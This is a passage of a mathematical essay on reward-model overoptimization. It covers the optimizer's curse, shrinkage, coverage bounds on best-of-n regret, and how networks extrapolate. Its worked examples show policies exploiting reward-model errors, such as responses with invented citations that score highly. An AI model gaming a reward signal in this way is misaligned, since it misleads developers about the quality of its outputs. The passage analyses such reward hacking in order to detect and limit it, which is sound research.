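If we draw 1,000 responses in the Gaussian example and keep the one with the highest signal X, its signal averages 4.58. This is because the highest of 1,000 normal draws averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the signals have a standard deviation of √2 (3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.58). Half of that average is true reward and half is noise.

| | Scoring by X | Scoring by X/2 |
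|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward of the selected response | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| True reward of the selected response | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Expected disappointment | 2.29 | 0 |
| True reward of the best of the 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| Loss from not selecting that one | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Halving every score makes the forecast correct, but the same response wins because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, for the same reason, a reward model that ranks all responses correctly is optimal for best-of-n whatever its scale.

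In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) make the same distinction for experiments that compare several treatments. They separate the error in forecasting the winner's value from regret, the amount by which the best available treatment beats the selected one. No correction was best for every purpose in their simulations. Splitting the data between selection and estimation gave the least biased forecasts when the treatments were similar. They recommend the uncorrected estimates for minimizing regret, since these use all the data to find the best treatment.

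Uniform shrinkage is just as limited under a KL penalty. If we replace the predicted reward with a + bX, the factor $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$ in the optimal policy becomes

$$\exp\Bigl(\frac{a+bX}{\beta}\Bigr)=\exp\Bigl(\frac{a}{\beta}\Bigr)\exp\Bigl(\frac{X}{\beta/b}\Bigr).$$

The part with a is the same for every response, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Optimizing X/2 with β = 1 therefore gives the same policy as optimizing X with β = 2.

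Shrinkage does change the policy if β stays fixed. In the Gaussian example with β = 1, optimizing X raises the average true reward to 1 and the KL divergence to 1 nat. Optimizing X/2 raises them to 0.5 and 0.25. If each nat of divergence is as bad for the developer as losing one point of true reward, optimizing X produces a net gain of zero and optimizing X/2 produces 0.25, the most that any policy based on X can achieve. But developers who try several values of β and keep the one that works best will get the same policy whether they optimize X or X/2.

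In an experiment on language models that rewrite their own instructions, shrinkage was much better at forecasting than at choosing. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had Qwen models propose four new versions of an instruction at a time. The system tested each version on a small set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. Hu and Tang also tested the versions on 600 other questions to measure their true accuracy. With 16 selection questions, the winner's true advantage over its group's average was only 1% to 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the model and task. Shrinking the measured advantages by a factor estimated from each run's logs brought their average within 0.6 percentage points of the true average, compared with an error of 5 points without shrinkage.

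Even uniform shrinkage could have changed some decisions here, because the system also had to decide each time whether to keep its current instruction. Suppose new versions lower accuracy by 2 points on average, and the noise variance is four times the variance of their true effects. The posterior mean of the improvement is then positive only if the measured gain exceeds 8 points. Hu and Tang tested a rule of this kind, but over whole runs it did no better than accepting any measured gain. The formulas assume that each decision uses new questions, but the system reused the same ones, so a lucky score may already have made the current instruction harder to replace.

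### When shrinkage changes the choice

Shrinkage can change the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has an exact label that reads 50. The other nine have very noisy labels, five of which read more than 50, and the highest reads 60. Each of those nine boxes holds 45 coins, so anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets five fewer coins than they would from the box with the exact label.

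Shrinkage can reverse the ranking of two responses when the reward model is noisier on one than the other. Suppose true rewards have mean 0 and variance 1 for both common and rare responses, and the reward model's noise has variance 0.25 for common responses and 4 for rare ones. The shrinkage factors are then 1/1.25 = 0.8 and 1/5 = 0.2. A common response with a raw score of 2 gets a predicted true reward of 1.6, and a rare response with a raw score of 3 gets 0.6, so the common response ranks higher after shrinkage.

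This makes a large difference over many draws. If 100 of 1,000 responses are of the rare kind, the highest raw score nearly always belongs to one of those 100. That score averages about 5.6, but the response is worth only about 1.2. Selecting by posterior mean almost always picks a common response instead, worth about 2.9.

That is the right choice if the variances and the prior are right, but it can still be wrong in a single case. The rare response with a raw score of 3 is truly better than the common one with a score of 2 about 16% of the time. Rare responses that are excellent will mostly lose. One with a true reward of 3 needs a raw score above 8 to beat a prediction of 1.6. That requires a noise term of more than 5, which happens about once in 160 times when the standard deviation is 2.

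The ranking also depends on how good the rare kind usually is. If its average true reward were 1.5 instead of 0, a raw score of 3 would give a posterior mean of 1.8, and the rare response should rank first. This could happen with a kind of proof that the base policy seldom finds but that usually works. A developer who shrinks all unusual responses toward the overall average would systematically miss such proofs.

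*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) argues that keeping the whole distribution of selected responses close to the base policy rejects responses that are slightly unusual but genuinely better. Its method subtracts a penalty from each response's score, with larger penalties for responses that are more unusual for the reward model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, an ordinary reward model's choices were correct 79.3% of the time at the best number of candidate answers, but only 71.5% of the time with 512 candidates. With the penalty, accuracy with 512 candidates was 81.1%.

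Unlike shrinkage, a penalty lowers noisy scores that are already below average instead of raising them. If the predictions were already correct posterior means, subtracting a penalty could only reduce the expected true reward of the selected response. The gain on GSM8K therefore suggests that this reward model scored unusual answers too high on average, relative to typical ones.

### Estimating the right amount of shrinkage

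Companies that run many randomized experiments on their products use empirical Bayes methods to correct the measured effects of the changes they adopt. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested such methods at Meta. In simulations with the right prior, shrinkage removed all selection bias, however strict the rule for selecting winners. It performed worse when the prior had the wrong mean. When true effects had much heavier tails than the assumed normal distribution, shrinking with a single prior was less accurate than making no correction.

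They also compared the estimates from 167 real experiments with the results when those experiments were repeated on new samples. Using a single prior for all experiments reduced the average error by 12%, but it shrank the estimates for the real winners too much. A hybrid method, which shrinks large estimates less, reduced the error by 21%.

The hybrid method would be risky for reward models. If the noise variance and the shared prior variance are both 1, it shrinks a score of 3 to 2.1 and a score of 10 to 9.6, whereas the single prior shrinks them to 1.5 and 5. Leaving the score of 10 almost unchanged makes sense in a randomized experiment, because sampling noise almost never produces an effect that large. But a reward model can give a very high score to a kind of response that is rare in its training data, and that score may be entirely error. The scores alone are not enough to determine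 whether the true rewards or the errors have the heavier tail.

Hu and Tang also found that the normal model was less accurate than the actual distribution of effects for predicting what fraction of a winner's measured advantage was real. Its predictions were off by 0.064 on average, compared with 0.034 using the actual distribution. The normal model gave the scores too much weight where a few proposals were catastrophically bad, because these increased the spread of true effects and made the measurements look more reliable than they were among the good proposals.

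All these corrections need independent information about the noise. Repeated ratings of the same response show how much raters disagree, but not how far the reward model's prediction is from the true reward. To measure that error, a developer needs new ratings of responses like the ones the optimizer selects.

### A perfect squared-error fit is already the posterior mean

A reward model that perfectly minimized expected squared error would produce no optimizer's curse. It would predict the conditional mean, which is the posterior mean, so its predictions would already include the right amount of shrinkage for each kind of response, with more for kinds that are harder to judge. By the earlier proof, the responses it scored highest would be worth their predicted rewards on average. An optimizer might still miss the best response for lack of information, but predicted and true reward would rise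 together.

This requires the prediction to be correct on average at every input the optimizer can reach, however rare. In general, only unlimited data could guarantee that, and only if the labels equalled the true reward on average. Real reward models meet none of these conditions.

Labels measure the true reward only if raters have no shared biases. If raters tend to give a 4 to confident answers that contain a subtle error and deserve a 2, the best possible fit predicts 4 for those answers. More ratings from the same people would reduce the model's uncertainty without correcting the error.

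Limited data brings back the optimizer's curse in a different form. Suppose there are 100 rare kinds of response, all truly worth 3, and the training set has four ratings of each. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the average of four has a standard error of 0.5. A model that simply learned these averages would predict about 4.25 for the kind with the highest average. An optimizer would favor that kind on every prompt where the policy can produce it. Drawing more responses doesn't average out the error, because the model repeats it each time it scores that kind.

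New human ratings of the selected responses would reveal the overestimate, because the errors in those ratings are independent of the selection. A second reward model is a less reliable check. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) proves that a second model trained on separate data can repeat the overestimate if both models have the same systematic errors. In the paper's examples, these errors come from regularization or from a model too simple to fit the truth.

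The average can also be correct for the base policy and wrong after optimization, as happened with MetricX-24, whose input omits the target language. Before optimization, a fluent Korean translation usually answers a request for Korean, so a high average score is reasonable. The policy that Liu and colleagues trained mostly used the wrong language, so a fluent Korean translation from it is much less likely to be what the user wanted, and the same score is too high.

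Even a model with all the right inputs can be wrong where data are rare, and regularization doesn't reliably make it underestimate reward there rather than overestimate it. Regularization also shrinks the penalties for rare faults. In the earlier ridge example, an invented citation lowered the predicted reward by only 0.02 points, so a response with an invented citation would beat an honest one in best-of-n selection if it scored 0.03 points higher on everything else.

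## How can a reward model be accurate on average and wrong where the optimizer goes?

If the earlier example also includes an odd kind of response that the reward model overrates, that mistake can reverse the gains from optimization while barely affecting the average error.

Suppose the true rewards of ordinary responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model predicts them perfectly. It is wrong only about the odd kind, which again has a base probability of 0.0001 and a predicted reward of 5, but now has a true reward of −1. This error adds 0.0001 × 36 = 0.0036 to the mean squared error, so the model still explains 99.6% of the variance in true reward. A test set of 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of containing none of the odd kind.

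Best-of-n selects the odd kind almost whenever it draws one, because only about one ordinary response in 3.5 million has a predicted reward above 5. The results depend heavily on n:

| Draws per prompt | Chance of drawing the odd kind | Predicted reward of the selected response | True reward of the selected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.16% | 1.77 | 1.76 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.53 | 2.47 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 3.41 | 2.84 |
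| 10,000 | 63% | 4.58 | 0.78 |

A developer who tested best-of-16 would see almost nothing wrong. True reward peaks at about 2.9, between 500 and 1,000 draws, then falls while predicted reward keeps rising. With 10,000 draws, the selected response is worse on average than with best-of-3.

### A bound on the error after optimization

The mean squared error under the base policy does limit the error under a new policy, but the limit depends on how different the two policies are. Let $w(y)=\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$ be the number of times more likely a response is under the new policy π than under the base policy $\pi_0$. To get an average under π, we can take an average under $\pi_0$ and weight each response by w. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares, so

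$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,|\hat r-r|=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\bigl[w\,|\hat r-r|\bigr]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\bigl[(\hat r-r)^2\bigr]}=\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here r is the true reward and $\varepsilon^2$ is the mean squared error under the base policy. The coverage coefficient C is the average of w over responses drawn from the new policy. It is 1 when the policies are identical and large when the new policy often produces responses that the base policy rarely does, so a large C means poor coverage.

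The bound can be almost exact. For example, a policy might produce the odd kind of response 10% of the time, 1,000 times as often as the base policy, and otherwise behave like the base policy. C is then about 101. With a root-mean-square error ε of 0.06, the bound is 0.602, and the reward model's actual average error on this policy's responses is 0.6. The policy's KL divergence from the base policy is only 0.6 nats.

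For best-of-n, w is the density $n u^{n-1}$ derived earlier, where u is a response's position in the ranking by predicted reward. This density never exceeds n, so C is at most n and the average error is at most √n × ε. Averaging the square of the density gives C = n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2.

In the example, the better version of the bound allows an average error of 4.2 points for best-of-10,000, and the actual error is 3.8. For best-of-16, it allows 0.17 points, and the actual error is 0.01. The bound is nearly tight when almost all the squared error falls on highly scored responses with a combined base probability of about 1/n, because best-of-n draws at least one of them on 63% of prompts. The worst possible reward model therefore depends on n, and a model that is safe at 16 draws may be close to the worst case at 10,000.

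At realistic error levels the guarantee is weak. Suppose a reward model on a five-point scale has a root-mean-square error of 0.5 relative to the true reward. The bound on the average error is then 1.4 points for best-of-16 and 4.0 points for best-of-128, which is the full width of the scale. To guarantee an average error of at most half a point at 128 draws, the developer would need a root-mean-square error of about 0.06. Real models may do much better than the bound, but we can't infer that from the root-mean-square error alone.

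KL divergence is a poor substitute for the coverage coefficient. If predicted rewards follow a normal distribution with variance $s^2$, the KL-penalized optimum has a KL divergence of $s^2/2\beta^2$ nats and a coverage coefficient of $e^{s^2/\beta^2}$. At 5 nats, the coefficient is about 22,000. Best-of-n reaches 5 nats at 402 draws, where its coefficient is only about 200. The bound on the average error is therefore about ten times as large for the KL-penalized policy as for best-of-n at the same divergence.

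*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a related result for developers who first correct the reward model with new labels and then train a policy on it. It bounds the resulting loss in terms of the error that remains on the responses they label and a coverage factor for those responses. If rewards have a fixed range, the error can't exceed that range, but the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large, so it matters a great deal which responses the developers label.

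*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for a given data distribution, a low enough average error guarantees a good policy. But for any fixed error above zero, there are data distributions under which a reward model with that error leads to a very bad policy. Similar failures remain possible when training penalizes distance from a reference policy.

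A "sufficiently low" error can be very small. A policy that produced only the odd kind of response would have a coverage coefficient of 10,000. To keep that policy's average error below 0.1, the bound requires a mean squared error of at most one in a million, 3,600 times smaller than in the example. Many individual texts have base probabilities far below 0.0001, so a guarantee that covers every possible policy for a language model is infeasible.

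### Guarantees for best-of-n

A developer cares about the quality of the final policy as well as the accuracy of the predictions. Regret measures how far its average true reward falls below that of some good comparison policy π*. Writing J for average true reward and $\hat J$ for average predicted reward, we can split the regret of the selected policy $\hat\pi$ into three parts:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\bigl[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\bigr]+\bigl[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\bigr]+\bigl[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\bigr].$$

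The first bracket is how much the reward model underrates the good policy. The second is positive if the optimizer fails to find responses that score as well as the good policy's. The third is how much the reward model overrates the selected responses. So underrating good responses and overrating selected ones can both cause regret.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, used this kind of argument to prove both what best-of-n can achieve and what no method can. Write $C^*$ for the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy. They show that for any selection method and any $C^*$ of at least 16 that the base policy allows, there is a case in which the regret is at least

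$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C^*\varepsilon^2}.$$

An example shows why no method can avoid such a limit. Suppose the base policy produces 10,000 kinds of response equally often, and the reward model gives all of them a 3. This is correct for every kind except one, which should get a 9. The mean squared error is 0.0036, as before. A policy that always produced the excellent kind would gain 6 points, and its coverage coefficient would be 10,000, so $\sqrt{C^*\varepsilon^2}$ is also 6. But nothing in the predictions distinguishes the excellent kind from the others. Under any method, at least one kind gets a probability of 1/10,000 or less, and the excellent kind could be that one.

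For best-of-n specifically, Huang and colleagues prove an upper limit on regret. If rewards lie between 0 and R, and n is at least a constant times $C^*\log(R/\varepsilon)$, then up to a constant factor the regret is at most

$$\frac{R\,C^*\log(R/\varepsilon)}{n}+\varepsilon\sqrt n.$$

The first term falls as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response as good as the comparison policy's. The second term comes from the bound on overrating and grows with n. Best-of-n has only one setting, n, so drawing more samples to reduce the first term also increases the second.

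The two terms are equal when n is $(R\,C^*\log(R/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$. At that point, regret is at most proportional to

$$\bigl(R\,C^*\varepsilon^2\log(R/\varepsilon)\bigr)^{1/3}.$$

This limit falls slowly as the reward model gets better. If we ignore the logarithm, cutting the mean squared error by a factor of 1,000 reduces the limit by a factor of 10. The same cut reduces the lower limit that applies to every method by a factor of about 32.

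A tighter proof would not close the gap. For any n, Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the comparison policy has good coverage but the regret of best-of-n is still about $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. As with the odd kind of response, the reward model is wrong about responses that are improbable under the base policy but turn up when n is large. They also show that for every choice of n, there is a case with a regret of at least about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. Another algorithm in the same paper, which penalizes poor coverage directly, reaches the limit for all methods.

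These are worst-case results, and the worst case changes with n. They prove that drawing more samples can be harmful, but not that it will be with any particular reward model. Best-of-n is also close to the best possible method when no response is much more than $C^*$ times as likely under the comparison policy as under the base policy. This happens when answers are either right or wrong. If the base policy is right 20% of the time, a policy that samples only from the base policy's correct answers makes each of them five times as likely, so the average and maximum ratios are both 5.

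Their experiments found both patterns. They generated about 20,000 answers to each problem in several mathematics and science tests, and applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws. With Mistral-7B as the base policy and a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project, best-of-8,192 was 12% less accurate than a single draw on GSM8K and 20% less accurate on MATH, a harder set of problems. With ArmoRM, one of the regression models that once topped RewardBench, best-of-8,192 was 64% more accurate than a single draw on GSM8K and about twice as accurate on MATH. For some combinations of task and reward model, accuracy never declined as n grew.

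For one GSM8K problem, the researchers plotted the scores of all the answers. ArmoRM gave its highest scores only to correct answers. With enough draws, best-of-n would therefore always choose a correct answer to that problem, despite ArmoRM's errors.

The theory is pessimistic partly because it measures average true reward, which a rare but extreme response can change a great deal. Sriraman and Block (2026), who also doubt that squared error is the right measure, replace average true reward with the win rate in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. The win rate is the chance that the selected response is better than a random one from the base policy, with ties counting as half. A bad response then counts as one loss, however bad it is. Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for the win rate, up to a logarithmic factor.

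Even so, making n too large lowers the selected response's win rate. In the example with the odd kind of response, its win rate against a random response is 98% at 100 draws, 92% at 1,000 and 47% at 10,000.

### How shrinkage can make a prediction too high

Regularization can raise a prediction by shrinking the penalty for a rare fault, as in the example of the invented citation. A regularized model can fit its training data very well and still give a bad response a high score, as an example with two inputs shows.

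Suppose the true reward is

$$r=x_1-2x_2,$$

where $x_1$ measures how thorough a response appears and $x_2$ measures how much invented material it contains, both relative to their averages. In the training data the two inputs are uncorrelated. Thoroughness has a variance of 1, but invented material is rare and has a variance of only 0.01. With a ridge penalty of 0.04, the factors derived earlier are 1/1.04 = 0.96 for the first weight and 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 for the second. The fitted model is therefore

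$$\hat r=0.96\,x_1-0.4\,x_2.$$

This model has a mean squared error of 0.027, and the true reward has a variance of 1.04, so the model explains about 97% of the variance. But for a response with $x_1=x_2=3$, it predicts about 1.7, while a model with the correct weights would predict the true reward, 3 − 6 = −3.

The direction of the error depends on the sign of the weight. If invented material were a rare virtue, so that the true reward was $x_1+2x_2$, the same response would have a true reward of 9, but the model would score it 4.1. Regularization makes the model give too little weight to both rare virtues and rare faults, but an optimizer can exploit only the faults.

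Best-of-n would not find responses like this if both inputs were independent and normally distributed under the base policy. Responses with high predicted rewards would have a high $x_1$ and a slightly low $x_2$, and their true reward would be about 5% higher than predicted. The risk is greater under reinforcement learning, because the policy may find a way of writing that raises both inputs together. Each one-unit increase in both inputs raises the predicted reward by 0.56 and lowers the true reward by 1. At $x_1=x_2=10$, the predicted reward is 5.6, higher than for all but a few in a billion ordinary responses, and the true reward is −10.

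More data of the same kind would not help if the penalty stayed at 0.04, because the variance of $x_2$ would still be 0.01. A smaller penalty or different data would help. If the developers added enough examples with invented material to raise the variance of $x_2$ to 1, the weight on $x_2$ would be −1.92, and the prediction at $x_1=x_2=3$ would be −2.9.

Bastani and colleagues construct a similar case about choosing a location for refugees. A person's outcome is bx wherever they go, where x is a single characteristic of the person and b is positive. Nearly everyone in the past data went to location B, so the data hardly show whether the effect of x is general or specific to B. Ridge regression splits the effect evenly between a general part and a part specific to B, so the model predicts bx at B and bx/2 at A. These predictions are accurate for nearly everyone in the data.

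For people with a negative x, the model predicts an outcome at A that is only half as bad as at B, so an optimizer sends them all to A. If x has a standard normal distribution, this raises the predicted average outcome by about 0.2b, although the real outcome doesn't change. The model compresses its predictions for A, the unfamiliar location, toward the average, which makes A look attractive for exactly the people with poor prospects.

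The effect can be large in a realistic setting. Bastani and colleagues simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 American locations, with characteristics modeled on real data. They designed the simulation so that no assignment could raise the expected employment rate, yet standard prediction models estimated gains of around 60%. Published studies of real refugee assignment used the same evaluation method and reported gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation doesn't prove those gains were false, and one of the research teams has since produced evidence of real gains without relying on a model's predictions.

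### An illusory optimum without regularization

A model that is too simple can go wrong in the same way even with unlimited data and no regularization. In another construction by Bastani and colleagues, a decision maker chooses a dose between 0 and 1. In one version, the outcome rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the dose increases to 0.99, then drops back to 0 at a dose of 1. The past data cover all doses evenly and contain no noise, and the model is a straight line through the origin.

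The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.995 and a mean squared error of 0.0033, and it explains 96% of the variance. It predicts that the best dose is 1, with an outcome of 0.995, but the true outcome at that dose is 0.

Suppose we treat the doses as responses, draw them evenly, and apply best-of-n with this model. A random dose has an average outcome of 0.5, while the highest-scoring of ten doses averages 0.87, so a little optimization helps. With 100 draws the average falls to 0.63. With 1,000 draws it falls to 0.10, far below that of a random dose, even though the model predicts 0.99.

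Bastani and colleagues describe the line as well calibrated because its errors are small on average over all doses, but the calibration curve leaves the diagonal in the top 1% of predictions. An ordinary calibration plot with ten equal groups would barely show this, because the top group would have an average prediction of 0.95 and an average outcome of 0.91. They acknowledge that the sharp drop at the end is artificial, and they needed it because the example has only one input. With many inputs, a simple model can be wrong about a small fraction of cases in many more places.

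Both constructions are consistent with the earlier proof that a perfect squared-error fit produces no optimizer's curse, because neither model fits perfectly. The straight line has the lowest squared error of any line through the origin, but it is not the conditional mean.

### What do networks predict far from their training data?

A linear model extends its trends indefinitely, so its predictions can become extreme on unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur et al., 2023) found that neural networks' predictions instead usually moved toward one constant value as inputs became less like the training data. This value was close to the best prediction a network could make without using the input, which for squared error is the average training label.

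They tested this on eight datasets, mostly of images, with three training losses: squared error, cross-entropy (the usual loss for classification) and a loss for networks that predict both a mean and a standard deviation. Some shifts were artificial, such as added blur, and others natural, such as sketches in place of photographs. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the classifier could separate the two, the closer the network's predictions tended to be to the constant.

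Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant vector, the bias. After training, the weights respond mainly to the few directions that training examples use. The internal representation of an unfamiliar input lies partly outside those directions, so the weights shrink it. This shrinkage accumulates over the layers until the biases largely determine the output. When Kang and colleagues set the representation at a late layer to zero, so that only the later biases remained, the output was close to the best constant prediction. They also proved versions of these results for a simplified type of network.

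In one of their experiments, a reward model trained with squared error took an image and predicted the reward for naming each of ten classes or for declining to answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. The best prediction that ignores the image is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 for every class. As the researchers added noise to pictures of cars, the predicted rewards moved toward −3.5 for every class and 0 for declining. A system that chose the action with the highest predicted reward therefore declined more and more often, which was the right choice.

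If reward models for language behaved like this, unfamiliar responses would get roughly average scores. An optimizer would then select familiar responses with high scores whenever it could find them. It would miss excellent unfamiliar responses, but it wouldn't select terrible ones.

That protection would fail on difficult prompts. Suppose the average training label is 3, and a problem is so hard that all the familiar kinds of answer correctly score below 2. Gibberish that gets the average score of 3 would then win. The same thing happened in the refugee example, where the unfamiliar location looked best for the people with the worst prospects. In the image experiment, the average reward for a risky choice was very low, so moving toward that average was safe. But a reward model scores every response on the same scale, and an average score may be higher than an unfamiliar response deserves.

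Kang and colleagues also found cases where predictions moved away from the constant:

- They altered images of handwritten digits with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the network's loss. A classifier's outputs for these images were further from the constant than its outputs for ordinary images. The altered images also produced larger internal representations, where most unfamiliar inputs produce smaller ones.
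- They added scattered bright and dark pixels to photographs of faces. A network that estimated age gave higher ages as the noise increased. The researchers suggest that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. When they blurred the same photographs, the predictions did move toward the constant.

The evidence for text is thin. In the main experiments, the researchers used only one text dataset, Amazon reviews, which they scored with DistilBERT, a small language model. To make the shift larger, they kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this choice alone may have brought the predictions closer to the constant. Large reward models start from much more capable language models and may represent unusual responses quite differently.

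Results from earlier sections are mixed. COMET scored empty translations too high but well below real ones, which fits a partial pull toward the average. Yu and colleagues, however, improved selection by penalizing unusual answers, which suggests that their reward model had scored some of them too high.

### Why a search for high scores finds the exceptions

A reward model's behaviour on typical unfamiliar inputs is weak evidence of its behaviour on the ones an optimizer selects. Suppose that, out of 1,000 unfamiliar responses from the base policy, the reward model gives 999 a score of about 3, the average, and mistakenly gives the remaining one a 5. A researcher who sampled unfamiliar responses at random would find an average score of about 3.002 and could reasonably conclude that the model scores them cautiously. But an optimizer would select the response that was mistakenly given a 5.

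The mistaken kind has a base probability of one in 100,000. A developer who applies best-of-128 to 10,000 prompts scores 1.28 million responses, which would include about 13 of that kind. This is about one prompt in 800, so the effect on average quality would be small. A test set of 1,000 responses would contain none of them 99% of the time. An optimizer scores far more responses than people ever rate, so it regularly encounters kinds of response missing from both the training and test data.

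When the policy happens to produce a response that the reward model mistakenly scores 5, the next reinforcement learning update makes similar responses more likely. If the KL penalty is weak, a few such responses can lead to a policy that produces almost nothing else, as in the earlier example with different values of β. Training may never get that far, because an update can't reinforce a response until the policy has produced it. With a base probability of one in 100,000, this takes about 100,000 samples on average.

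The two exceptions that Kang and colleagues found correspond to two ways a search can succeed. The altered digits came from a deliberate search for inputs that change the output, and a single step was enough. Reinforcement learning usually doesn't use the reward model's gradient with respect to the text, so its steps are much less precise, but it takes many of them. The noisy faces needed no search, because the noise happened to increase a feature that the network associated with age. A policy can raise its predicted reward in the same way, by increasing a feature associated with high ratings.

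If the reward model wrongly gives an excellent response a low score, best-of-n doesn't select it and reinforcement learning makes it less likely. Nobody sees the response to rate it, so the error stays in the model. Overrated responses do appear in the output, where new human ratings can expose them.

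## Which errors among top scores do the most damage?

Errors among the top scores do the most damage when the overrated responses are much worse than those scoring slightly lower, because the optimizer then replaces good responses with bad ones. If the overrated responses are still better than those below them, optimization keeps improving the output, but by less than the developer expected. The calibration curve shows which case applies.

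### The calibration curve

For a given prompt, let c(s) be the average true reward of the base-policy responses with predicted reward s. An optimized policy π makes each response w times as likely as the base policy does. For best-of-n, w depends only on a response's position in the ranking by predicted reward. For the exact KL-penalized optimum, w is exp(r̂/β)/Z. In both cases w is the same for all responses with the same score, so within such a group we can replace each true reward r by the group's average:

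$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w(\hat r)\,r]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w(\hat r)\,c(\hat r)]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[c(\hat r)].$$

The true reward after optimization is therefore the average of the old calibration curve over the new scores. Drawing more responses or lowering β moves probability from lower scores to higher ones. This shift can reduce the true reward only if the curve turns down somewhere.

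The optimizer's curse doesn't imply overoptimization. In the earlier Gaussian example, the curve for the raw signal X is X/2, which lies well below the diagonal at high scores but keeps rising, so more optimization always helps.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) work out how true reward changes as n grows in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. If the curve turns at most once, its slopes at the two ends determine the pattern. When it rises at the bottom and falls at the top, true reward first improves and then declines. When it falls at both ends, any optimization makes the output worse.

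According to their theorem, true reward has at most one peak or trough as the number of draws grows, for any bounded curve relating predicted to true reward. This fails for curves that turn several times. Suppose predicted rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are correct, except that responses with predictions between 0.99 and 0.999 are truly worth 0. True reward then reaches 0.82 at ten draws, falls to 0.30 at about 250 and climbs back toward 1, because larger samples usually contain a response predicted above 0.999.

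The curve has to be the one for a single prompt. Suppose half of all prompts are easy and half are hard, and every response scores either 2 or 4:

| | Share scoring 2 | True reward at 2 | Share scoring 4 | True reward at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts | 10% | 2 | 90% | 4.3 |
| Hard prompts | 90% | 2 | 10% | 1 |

On hard prompts, an optimizer that selects the responses scoring 4 lowers the average true reward from 1.9 to 1. This loss isn't visible in the calibration curve for all prompts, which looks nearly perfect because responses that score 2 are worth 2 and responses that score 4 are worth about 4. Any audit of the curve also needs true rewards from a source other than the reward model, which *Whether or Where?* (2026) requires for its own check of the tail.

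### Why reinforcement learning can do worse than the curve

The theorem covers best-of-n and the exact KL-penalized optimum, both of which preserve the relative probabilities of equally scored responses. Reinforcement learning in practice isn't guaranteed to preserve them, because it may reinforce whichever high-scoring behaviour it finds first.

Suppose 90% of the base policy's responses with a score of 4.5 are sound and worth 4.5, and the other 10% contain invented citations and are worth 1. The curve at 4.5 is 0.9 × 4.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.15. Best-of-n and the exact optimum both preserve the nine-to-one mix. But if the policy produces invented citations early in training, it may end up giving only responses that score 4.5 and are worth 1.

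Both kinds score the same, so the predicted reward does not push the policy back toward the original mix. The KL penalty does, but only weakly. Producing only the bad kind adds log 10, or 2.3 nats, of extra divergence. At β = 0.05 this is equivalent to 0.12 points of predicted reward, so a slightly higher score for the bad kind could outweigh it. The process can also favor the sound kind, and then training does better than the curve implies.

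### When the top 1% is wrong

A simple example shows how much the position of an error matters. Let the predicted rewards of base-policy responses lie evenly between 0 and 1. They are all correct, except that the top 1% of responses are truly worth 0. The winner of n draws has a score with density $nu^{n-1}$, and only scores up to 0.99 contribute any true reward:

$$\int_0^{0.99}u\cdot n u^{n-1}\,du=\frac{n}{n+1}\,0.99^{\,n+1}.$$

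Suppose instead that the model is wrong only about the bottom 1%, which are truly worth 1. The mean squared error is 0.0099 in both cases.

| Draws per prompt | Predicted reward | True reward, top 1% worth 0 | True reward, bottom 1% worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

When the error is at the top, best-of-100 is worse than a single draw and best-of-1,000 is almost worthless. The error does less damage at the bottom, because the optimizer misses some perfect responses but still finds others nearly as good.

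If the top-scoring 1% of responses are worthless, true reward peaks at nine or ten draws. More generally, if the worthless fraction at the top is $q$, the peak is at about $1/\sqrt q$ draws. Making worthless responses 100 times rarer, at 0.01%, therefore allows only ten times as many draws, about 100, before true reward starts to fall.

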